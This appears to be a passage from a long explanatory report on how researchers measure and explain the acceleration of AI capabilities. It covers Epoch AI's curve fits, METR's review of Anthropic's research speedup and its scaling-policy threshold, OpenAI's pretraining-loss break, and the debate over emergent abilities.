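Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures. The first was the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added so that the series started in March 2022. The second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon. On this scale, a straight line already means that the time horizon grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means that its doubling time keeps shrinking. The other two were new indexes, built from individual results by much the same method as the ECI. One covered maths and used MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and the MathArena collection.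 The other used WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

It also prepared four versions of each dataset: the frontier models at release; the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; a daily series that repeats the best score so far until there is a new record; and a daily series with a straight line between records.

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions were from later scores. It then repeated the process, adding one observation each time. It had decided in advance to rely mainly on the errors over the following six months, though it also checked the next observation alone and periods of three, nine and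 twelve months.

Small differences in error between curves could be due to chance, so Epoch AI repeated the comparison, leaving out one model at a time or, for a daily series, a tenth of the data. Any curve that had a lower error than the original best curve in at least 5% of these trials also counted as one of the best. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate method, not a formal statistical test.

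Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several of the accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

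The three measures are not fully independent, because the ECI includes some of the same tests as the maths index, and all three lean towards maths and programming, where answers are easy to check. The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before any had been released.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML scores best, so they showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on that kind of work. If that explains the steady trend, the acceleration was narrower than the ECI suggests. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a real break.

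### Did reasoning models cause the corner?

Epoch AI updated the two lines in September 2026. It counted every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as reasoning. It counted GPT-4.5 and all earlier models as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Each line uses only the models that set a record within their group, 13 for reasoning and 10 for non-reasoning. The reasoning frontier rose by 14 ECI points a year, and the non-reasoning frontier by 6.

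OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the best-fitting break and shortly after the end of its 90% interval. This apparent mismatch may be partly because the two pieces of the fitted line have to meet. In September 2024, the reasoning line was already almost five points above the non-reasoning line, and the two lines cross in about February 2024 if the reasoning line is extended backwards. A jump in September could therefore have moved the fitted break several months earlier, even if nothing had changed before September.

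But progress may have sped up before then. The non-reasoning frontier barely moved from GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then rose 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a flat year with a fast one, and the fast one began before any reasoning model came out. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, so the flat year could be partly due to measurement error. Epoch AI also warns that "reasoning" is a loose label, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer within the same few months.

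### An acceleration with a known answer

Nobody knows for certain whether a break in real data is genuine, so Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. In a typical run, they created 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over a decade. Model capability rose by 0.55 units a year, as in the real data, until the start of 2027, and twice as fast after that. Benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old rate. They added random noise, tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and kept only scores between 5% and 95%.

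They then treated the true capabilities as unknown and estimated them from the scores. They fitted a two-piece line to the frontier and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold. With moderate noise, detection took two to three months.

Three months is surprisingly fast, because doubling the speed for that long adds only about 0.14 units of capability, or a little over three ECI points. That is about as large as the uncertainty in a single model's score. Detection works in the simulation because it has about 60 models a year, so around 15 come out in those three months. Raising the noise from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and a fourfold speed-up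 was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold or eightfold one.

Ho and colleagues also ran the method on data with no acceleration. It raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method always caught it, 100 periods would produce 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so only about 40% of alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further study.

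The method can also miss a change. On the real data, it placed a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the threshold of 2, so this would not have qualified as an acceleration, even with more than a year of later data. A lower threshold would have caught it but also produced more false alarms.

The simulation also makes the task easier by assuming one sharp break. Epoch AI notes that a real acceleration might be more gradual, which would need a different method.

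### Choosing the break after seeing the data

Searching for the best break date makes a chance bend look more convincing than it is. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm at a date chosen in advance, and an analyst tries ten dates with independent results, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Neighbouring break dates share most of their data, so in practice the chance is lower than this, but still above 5%. AIC and BIC treat the break date as one extra parameter, which doesn't fully account for a search over 5,000 dates.

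Epoch AI resampled the data and repeated the search for a break, which includes some of this uncertainty in the final interval. Resampling can't account for the decision to look for a break because the chart already seemed to bend, or for the other measures and model lists an analyst might have tried. It also can't add information to a dataset of 17 points. The scores share some errors, because a mistake about one benchmark's difficulty affects every model tested on it.

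It is safer to state the expected range before the new scores arrive. Epoch AI's September 2026 trend gives a central forecast of 170 for a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. A score of 180 would be evidence of faster progress, with no need to search for a break in the trend. But the interval covers ten points, more than eight months of progress at the current rate, so scores could easily stay inside it for a while even if progress had moderately accelerated.

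### One past, several futures

Over a short period, a gentle curve looks much like a straight line. The difference between them is a slight bend, which noisy scores measure poorly, but a long-range forecast depends heavily on that bend. Suppose a series of models scores 130, 138 and 150 in three successive years. Three curves fitted to those scores give the following values:

| Year | Straight line | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
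|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129 | 130 | 130 |
| 1 | 139 | 138 | 138 |
| 2 | 149 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | 159 | 168 | 170 |
| 4 | 169 | 195 | 210 |
| 5 | 179 | 236 | 330 |

The straight line is never more than 1.4 points from the scores, well within the usual uncertainty, and the other two curves fit the scores exactly. By year 5, the forecasts range from 179 to 330, and in year 6 the hyperbolic curve goes to infinity. Another year of data would help rule out the straight line, but the other two curves would still be only two points apart.

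*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that growth might follow a hyperbola closely until it approaches some upper limit. A good hyperbolic fit therefore doesn't mean that AI will become infinitely capable on a particular date. If the limit is far above the starting point, growth could follow the curve only briefly but still cover an enormous range of capabilities. Exponential growth also tends to run into limits eventually, and the early data may not show where they are.

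The same data can even support a slowdown. METR's straight line through the logarithms of the time horizons has an *R*² of 0.98, but a high value doesn't rule out other curves. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models in minutes, without taking logarithms. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. This comparison is biased towards the S-curve, because METR minimized errors in the logarithms, not in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable.

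They also suggest why growth might look exponential and then stop. Overall ability may be the product of several technologies, each of which grows quickly and then levels off, so the total keeps rising only as long as new technologies arrive when old ones level off. In their account, better base models drove the early growth and reasoning took over later.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve began to flatten in June 2025. A curve of this shape is halfway to its ceiling when it begins to flatten, and the best models then had time horizons of about 100 minutes, so the curve implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 four days before the date on the paper, and even the lower end of that model's interval on METR's newer tasks is above 300 minutes. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, and did not offer the plateau as a firm one. Their own forecast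 proved fragile too, even though their curve had the smallest error on past data.

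## Working out why progress sped up in 2026

A fitted trend can show that progress has sped up but not why, and the cause affects what to expect next. Hiring more researchers or training one unusually large model gives a company a boost that eventually runs out. If AI does much of the research, though, each better model helps build the next one sooner, and the pace could keep rising. In 2026 the trend became steeper for both Anthropic's capability index and OpenAI's pretraining loss, and researchers disagreed about the cause in each case.

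### A model five months early

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners because the model was so good at hacking. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic reported a slope ratio for the first time. It calculated each model's AECI from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and fitted a line with one corner to the models that had set a company record. It tried the corner at each of the last three models before Mythos Preview and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

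The slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with the corner at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the corner at Opus 4.6. In the second case, Mythos Preview was the only model after the corner, so the later slope depended on a single score. That score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic also warned that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have raised or lowered the score.

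Measuring Mythos Preview's distance from the old trend doesn't require choosing where the trend bends. When Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days later, it compared both models with a straight line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. That line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, so it arrived about five months early (5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years). Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is within the usual error.

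Mythos Preview's size may explain the difference. It cost about five times as much to use as Opus, which suggests a much larger model, and a larger model can put a company ahead of its earlier trend once without changing its pace afterwards. The ordinary score of Opus 4.7 fits that explanation, but it is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. Anthropic's staff first had wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, about seven weeks before Opus 4.7 came out, so they had little time to use it in developing Opus 4.7.

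### Why Anthropic credited people

The cause of the speedup mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy included a threshold for when AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. In April the company concluded that AI had not reached it. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who confirmed that they had worked without much help from the weaker models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and the hardest to support publicly, because the details are secret.

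The timing supports the same conclusion. Any help from Mythos Preview would show up in its successors, so a steeper slope up to Mythos Preview could reflect help only from earlier models. Anthropic also followed up on several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person specified.

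On average, Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But researchers who write code four times as fast still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas at scale. Anthropic estimated that the gain less than doubled its overall pace of progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

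Survey answers of this kind are weak evidence in either direction. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's previous risk report in May, objected to a similar survey because it had few respondents and coarse questions, and because Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR agreed that the risk from AI automating research was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before AI could do all of the work.

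### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got a much closer look that autumn. According to Bot Mutiny, its team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

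METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the analyst's choices affected the estimate at least as much as chance did. METR concluded that the pace had probably about doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

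The ratio is only 1.4 when the data include every developer. METR considers it possible that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. If so, that error explains part of the company's apparent acceleration.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but described this judgment as very uncertain. If the figure is 80%, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the slope ratio, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

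The word "current" matters because METR thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. The cause of a speed-up can change while the speed stays the same. Suppose a new training method raises a company's pace from 15 points a year to 29, and a year later its benefits have mostly run out. If AI assistance has grown enough by then to fill the gap, the company still gains 29 points a year. Its chart shows one straight line after the bend, even though the training method caused the bend and AI now keeps the line steep.

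Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. One of the Anthropic researchers METR quotes favours a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that cause.

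### One jump or a lasting change?

A jump from one unusually good model can look like a change of pace for a while. Suppose a company's score rises by 15 points a year, but one model adds a one-off six points a few months after an analyst's chosen corner. Six months after the corner, the score has risen 13.5 points, or 27 a year, so the slope ratio is 1.8. After a full year it has risen 21 points, and the ratio is down to 1.4. If nothing else changes, the ratio keeps falling towards 1.

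Anthropic's estimate of its ratio went up instead, from about 1.7 in the system card for a recent Haiku model to about 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the pace of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. He also points out that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

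Scores for two later models also suggest faster progress. Kaplan reports that AECI rose from 175.8 for an internal model in August 2026 to 186.3 for one in November. The models were at most four months apart, so the rate was at least about 32 points a year, more than twice that of the trend that Mythos Preview broke. This estimate is noisy, though, because it uses only two models.

Progress could also have both jumped and changed pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after the first Mythos version, to allow time for the model to affect research, gave a ratio of 1.69. These ratios are lower than 1.9 because the jump accounts for some of the rise. dprkay tentatively concludes that the pace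 was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which makes the jump harder to explain. dprkay is unsure whether this finding applies to the jump as well as the slope. If Mythos Preview used no more compute than Anthropic's trend predicted, the smaller Opus 4.7 must have used considerably less. The jump could then reflect an ordinary large model and an undersized one, rather than a remarkable leap.

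dprkay also lists causes that have nothing to do with AI assistance. Two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. The shape of the trend might even come partly from the index, because people design new benchmarks in response to new models, and the error bars are wide enough for a single straight line.

### A late arrival of reasoning

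Another explanation accepts that progress sped up but traces it to an earlier cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts dating from 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR by comparing each company's trend separately. The industry's frontier sped up in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. nostalgebraist finds that this speedup came from OpenAI, which then pulled ahead of the other companies and set the frontier. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025.

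On this reading, each company roughly doubled its pace once. Nobody credited the 2024 change to AI coding agents, which weren't good enough then, so nostalgebraist questions whether they are needed to explain Anthropic's similar change. Perhaps Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. The frontier isn't moving at four times its original pace, as it would be if each company's doubling had been a separate speed-up of the whole field.

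This argument explains why METR's ratio is smaller when it includes all developers. OpenAI had already sped up early in METR's comparison period, so the industry's later speedup was smaller by comparison. The ratio is still above 1, at 1.4, and nostalgebraist can partly explain why. Anthropic was already improving a little faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so doubling its pace would make it faster than OpenAI was in 2025.

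The timing fits this explanation less well. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering, in February 2025. Its AECI was 10.5 points higher than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released eight months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, roughly the company's usual rate. The explanation therefore depends on something about larger-scale training that did not take effect until late 2025. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and could probably judge whether this happened, but little of that evidence is public. METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle the question, because a company could move computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster.

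METR and nostalgebraist both think that factors other than AI helped start the speedup, and they differ mainly on what has sustained it. If reasoning gave a single boost, scores should rise in a straight line that eventually flattens as the method matures, whereas if AI is increasingly driving the research, the line should keep getting steeper. One year of noisy scores is too little data to tell which is happening.

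### How much help would a doubling need?

Another way to test the AI explanation is to ask whether AI helps researchers enough to double the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much help that would take. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods, and AI assistance mainly helps researchers find better methods faster. If better methods normally supply half of all progress, researchers would have to find them three times as fast to double the total (½ × 3 + ½ = 2). If they supply two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough.

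Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the amount of work done. Researchers would then need to get nine times as much done to find methods three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra estimates that their work would need to speed up by four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

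Anthropic's April estimate implies a much higher requirement, a 40-fold gain, which is ten times the fourfold gain it had measured. Cotra's arithmetic would give the same figure if discovery grew with researchers' work raised to a power between 0.25 and 0.3, instead of 0.5. The table applies both assumptions to three productivity gains and leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Overall pace with Cotra's assumption | Overall pace implied by Anthropic's April estimate |
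|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.5–1.7 times | about 1.3 times |
| 12 times | 2.2–2.6 times | about 1.6 times |
| 40 times | 3.7–4.6 times | about 2 times |

Both versions support Anthropic's conclusion in April that a fourfold gain was not enough for a doubling. They disagree about a 12-fold gain, and METR's estimate of 1.9 lies between their results. The dispute is therefore about how much extra work by researchers helps when experiments still need scarce computing power, which neither side has measured directly. The 12-fold figure also comes from people's impressions of their own productivity, so it has the weaknesses METR found in the earlier survey.

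### The break in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss changed more abruptly than Anthropic's index. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the loss fell by 0.022 per year before February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Their calculation excludes the newest, unreleased model. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

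Measurement errors could exaggerate the break. OpenAI's change of tokenizer in 2024 came too early to cause a break in 2026, but it may have made the slope before the break too flat, and heavier training on code may have made the slope after it too steep.

Anthropic's figures, which come from different models and a different text, also show a speedup, so the whole change is unlikely to be an error. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.025 a year between February 2025 and April 2026, then by about 0.043 a year until November, or 1.7 times as fast. METR also sees a faster fall in 2026, though a less distinct one than OpenAI's. It suggests that part of the difference comes from the years before, when OpenAI's loss hardly moved while Anthropic's kept falling. A slope ratio divides by the earlier slope, so an unusually flat start can make the ratio very large.

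The flat start is central to the most detailed rival explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed several problems at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. Fixing the pretraining problems also let OpenAI put the computing power it had accumulated into larger models. Outside estimates are that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up further in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

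gw doesn't claim to have proved this but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and thinks METR should have included it in its analysis. Some simple arithmetic shows why it is attractive. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761, an average of 0.057 a year. OpenAI's researchers could have been finding improvements at that steady rate all along, while technical problems kept most of them out of finished models until 2026. The chart would still show a sharp corner, although research had never sped up.

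More computing power could have caused the break only if it increased suddenly. According to the usual scaling laws, a model's loss falls more slowly as its developer adds compute, so steady growth in compute should produce a flattening curve. Even if each doubling of compute lowered the loss by the same amount, a company that had been doubling its compute every year would need a 128-fold yearly increase to make the loss fall seven times as fast. A backlog of unused computing power could supply a large increase once, but not every year.

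Better methods can have the same effect as more compute because they get more from each calculation. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks these efficiency gains, rather than more compute, are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. The gains would help explain the break, but they wouldn't show who or what found the better methods.

AI assistance is a poor explanation for the start of the break. A model that came out in March 2026 after three or four months of training must have begun training by about the end of 2025, and its developers had to find the improvements before that. Only the weaker AI models of 2025 could have helped them. AI could have contributed much more to the later models, as METR believes it did at Anthropic. The loss figures don't show how much of the fall came from AI assistance and how much from the delayed research, because both would lower the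 loss over the same few months. If the backlog explanation is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its old ideas and spare computing power.

### Why the capability indexes showed no matching break

If OpenAI's base models began improving seven times as fast, a capability index might be expected to show a break at the same time, but METR reported that neither the public ECI nor its own index, the MCI, has one. This doesn't contradict METR's finding that the trend in Anthropic's scores changed slope in October 2025, because that finding concerns only one company.

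On 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well their base model predicts text and in how well they use additional output, such as by reasoning at length before answering. Using output better can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. The researchers think OpenAI's progress has relied on these two abilities in different proportions at different times. The ECI and MCI let a model use as much output as helps it, so their scores reflect both kinds of progress.

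Suppose a company's index rises by 14 points in 2025, two from better base models and 12 from better use of output. In 2026 it rises another 14, but ten come from better base models and four from better use of output. The index rises at the same rate in both years, while the part that depends on loss grows five times as fast in 2026. The break in the loss trend is real, but it reflects a change in the source of progress, not in its overall speed.

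METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its reports. The idea is consistent with Kaplan's finding that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability with almost no change in loss. Researchers could test it by measuring old and new models with little or no room to reason. If the explanation is right, OpenAI's scores under that restriction should show a break in early 2026. Anthropic could run a similar test on its own models, because the AECI already has separate entries for the same model with and without written reasoning.

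Under this explanation, the index would stay on its old line only if gains from using output slowed at about the same time as gains from pretraining rose. That could have happened because OpenAI moved staff and computing power to pretraining, because reasoning methods had already yielded their easiest improvements, or by coincidence. The index could also be too imprecise to show a moderate acceleration over nine months.

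### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic could not wait for researchers to settle the causes. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will take extra precautions, has a threshold for AI that automates research. A company can meet this threshold by having a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says its newest models are not close to doing. It can also meet the threshold by doubling the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline rate.

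The result depends on how the second condition is worded. In April Anthropic said it cared about the acceleration AI itself had caused. By METR's rough estimate, AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9. AI's share alone would raise the pace to about 1.7, short of a doubling. The version of the policy in force since July uses a looser test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the test requires it to be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. The company also has to compare its pace with the fastest sustained progress it made before AI was contributing much. It can meet the condition by either observing or expecting a doubling.

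Anthropic's public August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but acknowledged that the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

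METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The estimate was 1.97, with errors of tens of percent, so the data could hardly settle the question. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the hidden evidence, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

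Anthropic's view changed over about two weeks in the documents it filed for its stock market listing. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had already failed to notice one in time, and that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

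Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. Using expectations also makes sense for a threshold meant as an early warning, because by the time a steeper trend shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is months old. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a past trend. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models and has not said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

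Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also calls for ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and externally reviewed reports on progress. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to adopting them on its own. On 10 November, the company was still assessing the data and working out what meeting the threshold implied.

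## Whether a trend line gives warning of sudden gains

A trend in scores could give warning by forecasting the next model's overall score, when a particular ability will appear, or a change in the pace of progress. Most published trends forecast the overall score, but people who worry about surprises usually care more about particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and about changes of pace.

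An ability makes a sudden gain when it rises much more over an interval than the earlier trend implied. The gain doesn't have to come from a sudden change in the model.

### How steady progress produces an abrupt result

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰). At 95% per step it completes 36% of attempts, and at 99% it completes 82%. A gain of nine percentage points in per-step accuracy therefore takes the model from failing most attempts to completing most of them.

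The effect is stronger for longer tasks:

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Models with 90% and 95% reliability per step almost always fail the 100-step task. A tester who tried only the complete task would see two models fail and then a third succeed more than a third of the time.

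Someone who knew the number of steps and the reliability of each could have predicted all this. But in real tasks, some steps are harder than others, one mistake can cause several more, and a good model may notice and correct its mistakes. A jump is therefore much easier to explain this way afterwards than to predict.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first debated sudden gains by comparing models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. On a chart of score against size, the line stays at the level of guessing and then rises sharply. Their cases included eight tasks in which a model saw a few worked examples before answering a new question.

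On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, then scores jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

A flat trend line could mislead even a model's developers. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be at fault. Google later beat chance on the same test by enlarging its PaLM model from 62 to 540 billion parameters, without the redesign GPT-3's developers had proposed.

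Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent sudden gains to the way answers are scored. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect *L*-token answer is about *p*^*L*, the same arithmetic as in the 20-step task. As models grow, *p* can rise smoothly while the share of perfect answers seems to jump.

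"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains depend on how answers are scored, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four models of the GPT-3 family. The share of perfect answers jumped as the models got larger, but counting the wrong tokens in the same answers showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. A short test can easily hide this, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time.

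Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified in it appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no partial credit. Of the collection's 39 scoring rules, at most five showed any sign of emergence. When Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks where LaMDA had seemed to gain an ability suddenly and scored the probability it gave to each answer, the jump disappeared. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

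Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models gave increasing probability to the right answers while their accuracy stayed near chance. They still considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. They also couldn't tell from the smoother measure how large a model had to be before its accuracy rose.

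Later results partly support both sides. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, by the probability assigned to the correct answer and still found abrupt rises. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from several studies that a careful choice of scoring rule removes some, but not all, of the irregularity.

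The mirage argument therefore seems right about many of the original examples, but it helps less with forecasting than it first appears to. As Snell and colleagues point out, the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters in practice. For example, an attacker either gets into a bank's network or doesn't. A smooth underlying curve gives warning only if someone is already tracking it and knows how it relates to success.

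### Predicting one ability from the others

A model's scores on ordinary tests may indicate how close it is to an ability it doesn't yet have. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested this on 77 published base models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They suspected that some jumps looked abrupt only because earlier studies had so few models. A steep but smooth curve can look like a sudden jump when it is plotted from five models spread over a huge range of sizes.

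One study compressed each model's scores on standard benchmarks into three numbers, which captured about 97% of the variation between models. The first number, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80% on its own. The study then used 47 weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve that predicts success on a new task from the three numbers, and 30 stronger models to check it.

The method accurately predicted where models would go from near-chance to high scores on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Its predictions were much more accurate than those based on training compute. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the very large Llama 3.1-405B. The predictions remained accurate. In a separate test, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tasks from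 the scores of weaker models.

The curve can give warning only if weaker models already do at least slightly better than chance on the new task, because otherwise there is no trend to fit. Even then, it shows the level of general ability at which a new skill should appear, but not when a model will reach that level.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used release dates to predict benchmark scores in two steps. They fitted a straight line from release date to general ability, then an S-curve from general ability to a benchmark score. They tested this and five other methods on 38 past models, using only older models to predict newer ones. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points when the two-step method used Ruan's measure of general ability, and 12.5 when they predicted the benchmark score directly from the date. Both figures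 are fairly rough because they come from the few models that were at the frontier.

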